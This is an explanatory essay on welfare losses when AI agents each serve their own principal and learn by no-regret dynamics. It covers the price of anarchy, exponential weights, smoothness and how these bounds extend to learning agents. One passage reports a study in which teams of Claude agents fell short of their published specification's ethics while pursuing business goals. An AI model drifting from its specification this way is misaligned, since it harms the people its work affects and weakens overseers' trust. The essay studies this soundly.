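# Welfare guarantees for AI agents that each serve their own principal and learn by no-regret dynamics

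## Agents that serve their own principals, no-regret learning and the price of anarchy

In game theory, the price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when each member pursues its own interest without coordination. It compares the worst stable outcome of self-interested play with the best outcome a planner in full control could arrange. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the idea in 1999, and researchers have since worked it out for road traffic, auctions and the siting of facilities, among other settings. The same mathematics applies to AI agents. An AI agent often acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and encounters agents acting for other principals. Examples include a car that picks a route and a program that bids for work.

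Much of AI safety research studies whether a single agent does what its principal wants. An agent is individually aligned if its payoff is exactly its principal's payoff, with no weight on anyone else's. The questions here are how bad the total payoff can be when every agent is individually aligned, and whether it matters if the agents learn from experience instead of computing an equilibrium in advance.

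### Two roads

A hundred agents each have to send one car from the same start to the same destination. The wide road always takes 1 hour, and the narrow road takes x/100 hours when x cars use it. If all 100 cars take the narrow road, each trip takes 1 hour, and no agent can shorten its trip by switching alone, since the wide road also takes 1 hour. The total travel time is 100 hours. If the cars split evenly, fifty trips take 1 hour and fifty take half an hour, for a total of 75 hours, which is the lowest any split can achieve. The ratio of the two totals is 100/75 = 4/3.

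Under the even split, no car's cost is higher than before, and half the cars have their cost halved. But the split does not last. An agent on the wide road would cut its principal's cost by 0.49, to 0.51, by switching. The switch adds 0.01 to the cost of each of the 50 cars already on the narrow road, 0.50 in total, and none of that falls on the agent that moved. An individually aligned agent should therefore switch, even though the total cost rises from 75 to 75.01. After enough such switches, the narrow road is no longer faster and every car's cost is about 1.

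The economist Arthur Pigou discussed an example of this kind about a century ago. Roughgarden (2015) states in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that 4/3 is also the worst possible ratio for parallel roads whose travel times rise linearly with traffic, when the agents reach an equilibrium without randomising.

Welfare losses can be far larger in other games. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study principals who delegate to agents that then play against each other. They separate problems of control, where an agent fails its principal, from problems of cooperation, where faithful agents still do badly together. They prove that even when control is solved, so that both agents are perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with their principals, a game with two actions each and a single equilibrium can have a loss arbitrarily close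 to the full difference between the ideal outcome and the worst.

For example, in one prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.01 and the cooperator gets −0.01. Each agent does better by 0.01 if it defects, whatever the other does, so both end at 0 when they could have had 1. That loss is 98% of the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. Sourbut and colleagues also construct games in which the only equilibrium loses almost everything, even though the two agents' preferences become almost identical as the number of actions grows.

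### What kind of failure this is

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion when agents cooperate where people want competition, as in a market. The two-road example is a case of conflict, though it looks mild, because each agent cares only about its own car. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning every agent with its own principal cannot remove this kind of conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

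Who governs the agents also matters. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government, distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from shared environments, where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and from open environments with no central authority. A single owner of all 100 cars could order 50 of them onto the wide road. When several organisations own the cars, none of them can direct every car, and Reid and colleagues see new failures from misaligned incentives emerging once the environment is shared in this way.

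Teams of agents within one organisation go wrong in a different way. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single language models with teams of the same model on ten consultancy briefs and two software projects. On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. For Anthropic's Claude models, ethics meant adherence to the specification that the company had published and trained them to follow. Single Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher when the researchers excluded all refusals. Transcripts suggested that agents in the teams worked on narrow pieces of the task and lost track of the overall constraint. But these agents shared a goal, and Shen and colleagues explicitly distinguish them from agents that compete.

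De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that groups of AI agents can go wrong even without payoffs. They put 50 copies of a model in a group, repeatedly showed one of them everyone's current opinion and asked it for its own. The group drifted to the view the model favoured when it started evenly split, but could settle on the opposite view and stay there if a large enough majority held that view at the start. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers' theory allows a group to get stuck in this way on more than 60% of about 100 pairs of opinions.

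Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites both experiments for the claim that "alignment does not compose": a guarantee about each agent does not carry over to the group. Großmann also concedes that the studies use different notions of alignment and that none of them shows the agents to have been perfectly aligned beforehand. This weakens them as evidence for a single empirical finding. "Aligned" means following a developer's specification for Shen and colleagues, and keeping to one's own default opinion for De Marzo and colleagues. If it means serving one's principal's payoff, though, the claim needs no experiment. The two-road example proves it, because a hundred perfectly aligned agents incur a third more total travel time than necessary. The example does not show how much worse other games can be or whether agents that learn would end up in the bad outcome.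 Answering both questions requires exact definitions.

### Costs, payoffs and welfare

In a cost game each player i chooses a strategy sᵢ, the choices together form an outcome s, and player i pays a cost Cᵢ(s). The social cost C(s) is the sum of all players' costs. In a payoff game each player receives a payoff instead, and the yardstick is welfare, the total value produced. An outcome is a pure Nash equilibrium if no player gains by deviating alone. For costs this means

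Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative s′ᵢ,

where s₋ᵢ stands for the choices of everybody else. The price of anarchy of a cost game is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost, a ratio of at least 1. For payoffs it is the welfare of the worst equilibrium as a fraction of the highest possible welfare, so it is at most 1.

An example from Sourbut and colleagues illustrates the payoff version of the price of anarchy. Two cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a seafront road worth 2. If both take the motorway, each loses 3, and if both take the seafront road, each loses 2. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does. It yields 3 rather than 2 if the other car takes the motorway, and 6 rather than 0 if the other takes the seafront road. So both take the motorway, and welfare, the sum of their payoffs,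 is 6. Welfare would be 8 if they took different roads, so the price of anarchy is 6/8, or 3/4. The higher total would leave one passenger worse off, with 2 instead of 3.

Summing payoffs also requires a common scale. Sourbut and colleagues count an agent as aligned if it ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, as its principal does. They show that such agents can maximise the sum of their own payoffs and still give the principals the wrong relative weights. This cannot happen under the stricter definition, which requires each agent's payoff to equal its principal's.

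A welfare guarantee depends on whose gains are counted, and in auctions these include the seller's revenue. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, analyse markets in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt and the highest bidder pays its bid. They define welfare as the bidders' utilities plus the auctioneer's revenue. The payment cancels because it only moves money from bidder to platform, so welfare equals the winner's value for the prompt. Agents bid below their own values to keep a profit, so the prompt can go to an agent that doesn't value it most, and in the worst case welfare falls to 1 − 1/e of the optimum, about 63%. Trivedi and colleagues assume that users gain nothing beyond what they pay for, and they leave out side effects such as an agent's extra profit from an advertisement in its answer.

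### Four kinds of equilibrium

Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no pure Nash equilibrium. Every finite game has a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which players randomise independently and none can gain on average by deviating alone. But Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the result that, under standard assumptions about computation, no algorithm finds one in reasonable time in every two-player game. We should therefore not expect learning agents to do so either.

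Two wider notions avoid the difficulty by dropping independence. Imagine a mediator who draws a joint outcome from a known distribution σ and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying after hearing its recommendation. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator and play one fixed action:

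E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every fixed s′ᵢ, with s drawn from σ.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Roughgarden uses a small game to show that these three sets of equilibria differ. Four players each pick one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and each player's cost is the number of players who pick the same resource, including themselves.

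In a pure Nash equilibrium, all four players pick different resources and each has a cost of 1. In one mixed equilibrium, every player picks uniformly at random among the six resources. Each then shares a resource with an average of 1/2 other players, so the expected cost per player is 3/2.

The uniform distribution over outcomes in which one resource has two players and two other resources have one each is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. A player told to use a given resource shares it half the time, so its expected cost is 3/2. If it is sharing, two players are on the other five resources, and moving to one of those resources costs 1 + 2/5 on average. If it is alone, three players are on the other five, and moving costs 1 + 3/5 on average. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected cost of moving is also 3/2, and the player has no reason to disobey.

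If we keep only the outcomes whose occupied resources are exactly {0, 2, 4} or exactly {1, 3, 5}, a player that commits in advance to one resource still has an average cost of 3/2, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to use resource 2 can infer that resource 3 is empty and move there, where its cost would be 1.

No equilibrium of this game has an expected cost above 3/2 per player. A player who picks a resource at random has an expected cost of 1 + 3/6 whatever the other three do, so some fixed resource does at least that well. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 for pure Nash equilibria and 3/2 for each of the three wider notions. Which value applies depends on the set of equilibria that describes the agents, which for learning agents is the widest.

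### Regret, and why a learner must randomise

Suppose an agent chooses among k actions in each of n rounds, and every action's payoff lies between 0 and h. Write uₐ(t) for the payoff of action a in round t and a(t) for the action chosen. The average external regret is

(1/n) · [ maxₐ Σₜ uₐ(t) − Σₜ u₍ₐ₍ₜ₎₎(t) ],

the amount per round by which the single best fixed action, in hindsight, would have beaten the agent's actual play. The comparison holds everyone else's play as it was, and ignores how others might have reacted. An agent learns without regret if this average goes to zero as rounds accumulate.

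Swap regret is stricter than external regret. It compares an agent's actual play with the best result it could have had by replacing each action with another every time it used that action. Suppose Roughgarden's four players cycle forever through the outcomes of the coarse equilibrium above. Each player's cost averages 3/2 per round, the same as if it had always used any one resource, so its external regret is zero. But if a player had always moved one resource along (from 2 to 3, from 5 to 0), its cost would have been 1 every round, so its swap regret is 1/2 per round.

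No deterministic learning rule can guarantee vanishing regret against an adversary. This includes the rule of playing whichever action has done best so far, which works well when payoffs come from a fixed distribution. In Hartline's proof, an adversary who knows the rule predicts the learner's next action, gives it a payoff of 0 and gives every other action 1. The learner earns nothing in n rounds. At least one action was played in at most half of those rounds and would have earned at least n/2, so regret is at least 1/2 per round. Other adaptive agents are seldom this malicious, but a guarantee that holds against any of them must cover this case. Randomising makes such a guarantee possible because nobody can set the payoffs to fit an action the learner has not yet drawn.

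### Exponential weights

The best-known rule that does this is exponential weights. The agent gives every action an initial weight of 1 and chooses a learning rate ε between 0 and 1. In each round, it picks an action with probability proportional to its weight, then looks at the payoffs of all the actions and multiplies the weight of each action a by (1+ε) raised to the power uₐ/h. Good actions quickly become more likely, but every action keeps a positive probability.

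Hartline works through a four-round example with two actions, payoffs of 0 or 1 and ε = 1, so an action's weight doubles whenever its payoff is 1.

| Round | Weights | Probabilities | Payoffs | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1, 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 4/5, 1/5 | 0, 1 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 | 1/3 |

The learner expects 1.7 in total. Either action alone would have earned 2, so regret is 0.3, or 0.075 per round.

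The general guarantee comes from tracking the sum of the weights. Let p be the expected payoff in some round. Since (1+ε)ᶻ ≤ 1 + εz for z between 0 and 1, the round multiplies the sum by at most 1 + εp/h, which is at most exp(εp/h). (In the run above the sum goes 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, and each factor is exactly 1 + p.) The sum starts at k. If EW is the learner's total expected payoff, the sum ends no higher than k · exp(ε·EW/h). It also ends no lower than the weight of the best action by itself, which is (1+ε) to the power OPT/h, where OPT is that action's total payoff. Taking logarithms and using ln(1+ε) ≥ ε − ε²/2 gives

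EW ≥ (1 − ε) · OPT − (h/ε) · ln k.

OPT is at most hn, so the learner falls short by at most εhn + (h/ε) ln k. A high learning rate makes the εhn term large, because the learner overreacts to noise; a low one makes the other term large, because it takes too long to find the good actions. The terms are equal at ε = √(ln k / n), and dividing by n leaves an expected regret per round of at most

2h√(ln k / n).

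With two actions, payoffs up to 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.017. With 100 actions it is 0.043, so it stays small even when agents have many actions. With two actions and only four rounds it is 0.83, which guarantees little when payoffs are at most 1.

The rule needs the payoffs of actions the agent did not take, but an agent on the wide road may not observe the traffic on the narrow one. A variant called Exp3 needs only the payoff of the action taken. It occasionally tries a random action, divides the payoff it receives by the probability of having chosen that action, and records zero for every other action. These estimates are correct on average but noisy, and the bound grows to 2.63h√(k ln k / n). For 100 actions, this is about 13 times the earlier bound, so the agent needs more rounds to reach the same guarantee.

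Exponential weights is a mean-based learner, which means it almost never plays an action whose average past payoff is clearly below another's, even if payoffs have recently changed. In round 3 of the run, for example, it puts 80% probability on the action that has just stopped yielding a payoff.

### Where low regret leads

Let every agent in a game learn in some such way for n rounds. Pick one of those rounds at random, and call the resulting distribution of outcomes σ. Player i's average cost over the n rounds equals E[Cᵢ(s)] under σ, and the average cost it would have paid with a fixed action s′ᵢ equals E[Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)]. To say that player i has external regret of at most r is therefore to say that

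E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] + r for every fixed s′ᵢ,

which is the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium with a slack of r. As every player's regret goes to zero, σ approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The same argument ties vanishing swap regret to correlated equilibria. Nothing in it depends on which algorithm an agent runs, or on whether it runs one at all. Low regret is enough, whatever the reason for it, though whether agents built on language models have low regret is a separate and empirical matter.

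Average play converges, but the moves in individual rounds may keep changing. Hartline describes two players in a version of rock-paper-scissors with a penalty for ties, who take turns switching to the best reply. They cycle through the six untied pairs of moves forever, and the long-run frequencies of these pairs form a correlated equilibrium.

On the two roads, any agent could take the wide road every time for a cost of 1. If each agent's regret is at most r, its average cost is therefore at most 1 + r, and the average total is at most 100(1 + r). With r = 0.01 that is 101, or 1.35 times the optimum. But learning does not improve on the equilibrium either. Always taking the narrow road never costs an agent more than its actual choice did, and costs strictly less in any round in which it shared the wide road with another car. If no agent has regret, then at most one car at a time is on the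 wide road and the total lies between 99.01 and 100, so the agents cannot stay at the optimal even split.

The upper bound was easy to prove because the wide road takes the same time whatever the other players choose. Most games have no option like that, so bounding the total requires a limit on how much the players' choices can hurt one another. Roughgarden calls the condition that provides this limit smoothness.

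## Smoothness and the welfare guarantee for learning agents

Researchers first bounded the losses of learning agents one class of games at a time. In *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) dropped the assumption that players reach an equilibrium and assumed only that each player's average regret goes to zero. They defined the price of total anarchy as the worst possible ratio of the average social cost over all rounds to the optimal cost. Players at a Nash equilibrium have no regret, so this price is at least as high as the ordinary price of anarchy. In most of the games they studied, the two were equal.

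In congestion games whose costs rise linearly with use, learners' total cost is at most 2.5 times the optimum, the same bound as for a pure Nash equilibrium. In valid games, a class that includes games where firms decide which markets to enter, learners achieve at least half of the optimal welfare, which matches the equilibrium bound.

The match does not always hold in a game where jobs choose among identical network links and the social cost is the load on the busiest link. With two links, the price is 3/2 for both equilibria and learners. As the number of links ℓ grows, the price for equilibria rises only like log ℓ / log log ℓ, but the price for learners rises at least as fast as √ℓ. Low regret keeps each job's average delay down, but the jobs can still take turns crowding onto one link, so that some link is overloaded in every round. The general theorem below doesn't cover this game because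 it applies to social costs that are sums of the players' costs, and the load on the busiest link is not such a sum.

### Learners among players who behave arbitrarily

Blum and colleagues also asked what happens when only some players minimise regret and the rest do anything, whether through error or malice. In one of their games, sellers choose each day where in a city to set up their souvenir stands, and every tourist buys from the first stand on their path. Total sales are the same wherever the stands are, so they judge outcomes by the sales of the worst-off seller.

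Suppose there are 100 tourists and five sellers, so a fair share is 20 souvenirs. Without one of the sellers, the other four sell 25 each on average. If the fifth seller then copies the location of a randomly chosen rival, the two split that rival's customers, and the fifth sells at least 12.5 on average.

But the rivals may move every day, while a seller's regret is measured against a single fixed location. Blum and colleagues therefore draw the location at random from all those the rivals used on any day. If a location from day 3 does badly on day 8, a location from day 8 does well enough on day 3 to make up the shortfall, so the average over all pairs of days is still at least 12.5. Some fixed location does at least as well as that average, so a seller with vanishing regret sells at least 12.5 a day in the long run, whatever the other four do.

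For valid games in which extra activity never lowers welfare, Blum and colleagues proved that players who behave arbitrarily cannot push welfare below half of what the learners could have achieved by themselves. This benchmark leaves out any value the arbitrary players might have added by behaving well, so the guarantee is weaker than it may seem. In some other games, arbitrary players can make both total welfare and the learners' own payoffs as bad as they like.

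### Smooth games

Blum and colleagues needed a separate argument for each class of games. Roughgarden found that most such proofs use the same inequality.

Let s be the current outcome and o another outcome, usually the optimal one. Imagine that player 1 switches from its part of s to its part of o while everyone else stays put. Then player 1 switches back, player 2 tries its part of o, and so on. Add up the cost that each player would pay during its own switch. A cost game is (λ, μ)-smooth if this sum is never too large, which means that for every pair of outcomes s and o,

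Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(o) + μ · C(s),

with λ > 0 and μ < 1. If players had no effect on one another, each would pay exactly what it pays under o, and λ = 1 and μ = 0 would do. Higher values allow for the harm that players do to someone who switches into the middle of the current outcome.

In the two-road game, let s put all 100 cars on the narrow road and let o be the even split. The fifty cars that stay on the narrow road under o each add 1 to the sum. Each of the other fifty would also add 1 by moving to the wide road alone, so the sum is 100. Since C(o) = 75 and C(s) = 100, the values λ = 1 and μ = 1/4 give a right-hand side of 75 + 25 = 100, which equals the sum. Some algebra shows that the same two values work for every other pair of outcomes in this game.

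For payoffs the inequality turns round. A payoff game with payoffs Πᵢ and welfare W is (λ, μ)-smooth if

Σᵢ Πᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ · W(o) − μ · W(s).

A player who switches to its part of the optimum must still do reasonably well, though the requirement is weaker when the players are already producing more value.

Smoothness gives a bound on the price of anarchy in three lines. Let s be a pure Nash equilibrium and o an optimal outcome. Then

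1. C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s), because the social cost is the sum of the players' costs;
2. Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ), **because s is an equilibrium**, so no player gains by switching alone to its part of o;
3. Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(o) + μ · C(s), because the game is smooth.

Moving μ · C(s) to the left and dividing by 1 − μ gives

C(s) ≤ λ/(1−μ) · C(o).

For the two roads this is 1/(3/4) = 4/3, exactly the agents' loss. The same steps applied to payoffs show that an equilibrium achieves at least λ/(1+μ) of the optimal welfare. A game may be smooth for many pairs (λ, μ), and the best bound they give is its robust price of anarchy.

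Only line 2 uses the equilibrium condition. That condition rules out every profitable deviation, but the proof only needs each player i not to gain by switching to oᵢ, an action that stays the same whatever the other players do. External regret also compares an agent's performance with that of fixed actions, so the proof carries over to learners.

### From equilibrium to learning agents

Take a coarse correlated equilibrium σ, where no player gains by committing in advance to a fixed action. With s drawn from σ, the three lines become

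E[C(s)] = Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ λ · C(o) + μ · E[C(s)].

The first inequality is the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium, with oᵢ as the fixed action. The second applies smoothness to each outcome that σ might produce and takes the average. Many of those outcomes are not equilibria, so the definition of smoothness has to cover every s. Rearranging gives E[C(s)] ≤ λ/(1−μ) · C(o), the same ratio as before. Roughgarden calls this an extension theorem because a smoothness bound proved for pure equilibria also holds for the much larger set of coarse correlated equilibria.

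For agents that are still learning, we can keep track of how far they are from having no regret. Let them play n rounds with outcomes s¹, …, sⁿ, and let

δᵢ(t) = Cᵢ(sᵗ) − Cᵢ(oᵢ, sᵗ₋ᵢ)

be the amount that agent i would have saved in round t by playing oᵢ. Each agent's cost is what it would have paid with oᵢ plus δᵢ(t). Adding up over the agents and using smoothness gives, for every round,

C(sᵗ) ≤ λ · C(o) + μ · C(sᵗ) + Σᵢ δᵢ(t).

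Now average over the n rounds. Agent i's average external regret rᵢ measures its shortfall against the best fixed action, and oᵢ is one of the fixed actions, so the average of δᵢ(t) is at most rᵢ. Therefore

(1/n) · Σₜ C(sᵗ) ≤ λ/(1−μ) · C(o) + (Σᵢ rᵢ)/(1−μ).

As the regrets go to zero, the last term disappears and the average cost satisfies the same bound as the cost of an equilibrium. *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues, 2015) gives the payoff version, where average welfare is at least λ/(1+μ) times the optimum, minus (Σᵢ rᵢ)/(1+μ).

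Agents don't need to know the optimum, because an agent with low regret does nearly as well as it would have with any fixed action, including the one a planner would have assigned to it. But the guarantee covers only the total over all agents, averaged over all rounds, so a single round can be worse than the bound, and a single principal can do badly throughout.

The error term matters in practice because it adds up the regret of every agent. Suppose 100 agents with ten actions each play for 10,000 rounds, every cost lies between 0 and 1, and μ = 1/3. If we treat one minus the cost as a payoff, exponential weights gives each agent an expected regret of at most 2√(ln 10 / 10,000), or about 0.0303 per round. The total for 100 agents is at most about 3.03, and dividing by 1 − μ = 2/3 gives an error term of up to about 4.55 units of total cost per round.

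How much an error of 4.6 matters depends on the optimal total cost. With λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, the ratio λ/(1−μ) is 2.5. If the optimum is 20 per round, the bound is 50 + 4.6 and the error hardly matters, but if the optimum is 2, the bound is 5 + 4.6 and the error nearly doubles it. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. For agents that see only the cost of the action they took, the bound for Exp3 gives an error of about 19 in the same setting.

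### What the theorem does not need

The theorem does not require the agents' play to converge. It covers Roughgarden's example of four players who cycle forever among their resources without external regret, and Blum and colleagues show that souvenir sellers without regret can also keep moving forever.

Low regret implies little else about how agents behave. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that agents who each learn separately can play strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Play can also be chaotic even when every agent has zero swap regret and the game is very small. The theorem can therefore bound a group's total cost even when nobody could predict the agents' moves.

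The theorem also doesn't require a particular learning algorithm, but it does require low regret, which some sensible-looking ways of adapting fail to achieve. In best-response dynamics, for example, players take turns switching to whatever is best against the others' current choices. Roughgarden cites a result by Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta that, in some valid games with m players, this process visits only outcomes with 1/m of the optimal welfare, although learners without regret would achieve half. Blum and colleagues point out that in one such game, the players' average payoffs shrink towards zero as the number of players grows, even though each player could have secured a payoff of 1 in every round.

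Roughgarden recovers a guarantee for best responses in some smooth games that have a potential function, such as congestion games. When one player switches strategy alone, the potential function changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. If the player with the most to gain always moves next, the total cost is at most slightly above the smoothness bound in all but a limited number of rounds.

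The guarantee also doesn't require the agents to choose independently. The proof never multiplies the probabilities of different agents' choices, and Roughgarden states the theorem for joint distributions of any form. This is useful for AI agents because copies of one model may well make correlated choices, and the guarantee still holds for them if their regret is low.

Correlation can, however, raise the regret itself. Suppose 100 copies choose between two identical roads that each take x/100 hours with x cars, and a shared random seed sends them all down the same road, left or right with equal probability. Every trip takes 1 hour. A copy that always went left would share the road with the other 99 half the time and have it to itself otherwise, for an average of about 0.5 hours. Each copy's regret is therefore about 0.5 per round, which makes the error term too large for the theorem to give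 a useful bound. Exponential weights guarantees low regret only if the payoffs in a round do not depend on the action the agent is about to draw. A shared seed breaks that condition, so copies of a model that randomise should do so separately.

In some games, a welfare guarantee holds even if a few of the agents behave arbitrarily instead of learning. For valid games, where λ = μ = 1, smoothness gives a short proof. Let o be the best outcome that the learners could reach by themselves. Total welfare W(s) is at least the sum of the learners' payoffs. Apart from regret, that sum is at least what they would get by switching one at a time to o, which by smoothness is at least W(o) − W(s). Hence W(s) ≥ W(o)/2. In cost games, the bound has an extra term that depends on what the arbitrary players do, so it protects the learners much less. For example, a faulty agent that keeps driving round the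 city slows the learners down, however well they learn.

### Two ways to ask less of the game

Roughgarden notes that two weaker conditions lead to all the same results. First, the smoothness inequality only needs to hold for one optimal outcome o and every s, because the proof uses no other comparison.

The choice of o can matter. Suppose two bidders value an item at 1 and 2, and the highest bidder wins and pays the other's bid. If they bid 0 and 1/3, the outcome is optimal because the item goes to the bidder who values it most. But the bid of 1/3 loses if the first bidder bids 1, so this o fails the test. If the second bidder instead bids its full value of 2, the outcome is still optimal, and the bid wins even against a bid of 1. A smoothness proof can use this second o.

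The other relaxation is in the first line of the proof, where the players' payoffs may sum to less than welfare because the argument requires only W(s) ≥ Σᵢ Πᵢ(s). Welfare in an auction can therefore include the seller's revenue, even though the seller is not a player. Similarly, in cost games the players' costs may sum to more than the social cost.

This slack allows the social cost to be less than the sum of the agents' costs, but not greater. If the social cost includes the harm that exhaust fumes do to people who live beside the road, it exceeds that sum and the first line fails. The theorem still bounds the costs to the agents' principals, but not the harm to the residents.

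### Agents that come close to equilibrium

Real agents may stop improving before their regret reaches zero. The error term handles this when we know the regret in absolute units. If we know only that each agent is within some percentage of its best fixed action, a relative version is more convenient. Suppose that for every player i and every fixed action s′ᵢ,

E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ (1+ε) · E[Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)].

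Line 2 of the proof now has a factor of 1 + ε, so that

E[C(s)] ≤ (1+ε) · (λ · C(o) + μ · E[C(s)]),

and rearranging gives

E[C(s)] ≤ (1+ε)λ / (1 − μ(1+ε)) · C(o),

as long as μ(1+ε) is below 1. Congestion games with affine costs, meaning costs of the form ax + b, are smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The numerator is then 5(1+ε)/3 and the denominator is (2−ε)/3, so the bound is

5(1+ε)/(2−ε) for ε < 2.

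With no slack, the bound is 2.5. It rises to 2.9 if each agent's cost is up to 10% higher than its best fixed action would have given, to 5 at 50%, and to 10 at 100%. These values of λ and μ give no bound once ε reaches 2, but Roughgarden cites work that gets a finite bound for every ε by choosing λ and μ separately for each one.

The payoff version of the guarantee weakens more gradually. If each agent gets at least a fraction 1 − ε of what its best fixed action would yield, welfare is at least (1−ε)λ/(1+μ(1−ε)) of the optimum. With λ = μ = 1, a 10% shortfall lowers the guarantee from 50% to about 47% of the optimum.

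These are worst cases, and a little slack can also help. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) studies traffic with so many drivers that no single driver affects travel times. In one example, drivers pass through ten copies of the two-road network in a row. At equilibrium, everyone takes the narrow road every time. If each driver instead takes the wide road in one of the ten copies, with these choices spread evenly across the copies, every driver's route is about 1% slower than the fastest one available, but everyone's travel time is 9% lower than at equilibrium.

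For this kind of traffic with linear travel times, λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, so the general formula becomes 4(1+ε)/(3−ε). With ε = 0.01, this limits total travel time to 1.35 times the optimum. That bound alone would allow total travel time to be 35% higher than at an exact equilibrium. Cheng and Jiang prove a much tighter limit: total travel time can differ from its exact-equilibrium value by at most roughly √ε in either direction, which is about 10% here. Their result suggests that small errors by agents do limited damage, and that a navigation service could use drivers' tolerance of slightly slower routes to reduce congestion.

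### How fast learning agents reach the bound

The basic theorem holds however the agents achieve low regret, but with ordinary algorithms such as exponential weights, the guaranteed error for m agents with k actions shrinks only in proportion to m√(ln k / n). That rate is the best possible against an adversary. Other learning agents usually change their play gradually, which makes them more predictable than an adversary, and specialised algorithms can exploit this.

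Syrgkanis and colleagues analysed "optimistic" algorithms, which give extra weight to recent payoffs. A simple version counts the last round's payoffs twice, as if they were about to recur. Such an algorithm's total regret is at most a constant, plus a term that grows when its payoffs change from round to round, minus a term that grows when its own play changes. An agent's payoffs change only when other agents change their play. If every agent learns slowly enough, the subtracted terms outweigh the added ones when summed over all agents, so the agents' combined regret stays bounded however long they play. The error in average welfare then falls in proportion to m² ln k / n.

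For the optimistic form of exponential weights, the theorem bounds the summed regret by 2m(m−1) ln k. This grows roughly with the square of m, so with many agents it takes many rounds to improve on the ordinary bound. With the earlier 100 agents, ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the resulting error is about 6.8 per round, worse than the 4.6 from the ordinary bound. The optimistic bound is better after about 23,000 rounds. After a million rounds, it gives an error of 0.07, compared with 0.46 from the ordinary bound.

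Every agent must use an algorithm of this type, though not necessarily the same one. If some opponents do something else, a modified version of the algorithm keeps an agent's average regret at roughly 1/√n, so the agent loses little by trying it. The more demanding assumption is that, after each round, an agent learns the expected payoff of each of its actions, averaged over the random choices the others might have made. In reality, an agent would at best see how its actions would have done against the choices the others did make.

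*Learning in Games* (Foster, Li and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between expected and actual costs with two agents that each pick one of two servers. If both start by choosing each server with equal probability, the servers have equal expected costs, so agents that see only expected costs never change their behaviour and have no regret. The actual costs depend on whether the agents happen to pick the same server, and regret measured by actual costs fluctuates by an amount that shrinks only like 1/√n.

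Foster and colleagues avoid the need for expected payoffs by accepting a slightly worse ratio. They ask only that an agent's total cost, multiplied by 1 − ε, be at most the cost of any fixed action plus A/ε, where A does not grow quickly with the number of rounds. Plain exponential weights with learning rate ε meets this condition with A = ln k. Putting the condition into the smoothness proof gives an average cost of at most

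λ/(1−μ−ε) · C(o) + m · ln k / (n · ε · (1−μ−ε)).

In the running example with ε = 0.05, the ratio rises from 2.5 to 2.7, but the error falls from 4.6 to about 0.75. If the optimum is 20, the two bounds are nearly the same, at about 55, but if it is 2, the new bound is 6.2 instead of 9.6. The better analysis therefore improves the bound most when the optimum is small, and it applies to agents that run a standard algorithm.

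A similar bound holds with high probability as well as on average. Foster and colleagues also cover agents that see only the cost of the action they took, with a term of order k ln n in place of ln k. These agents need a different algorithm, because Exp3 does not seem to meet the paper's condition. Foster and colleagues also extend the results to populations in which agents come and go.

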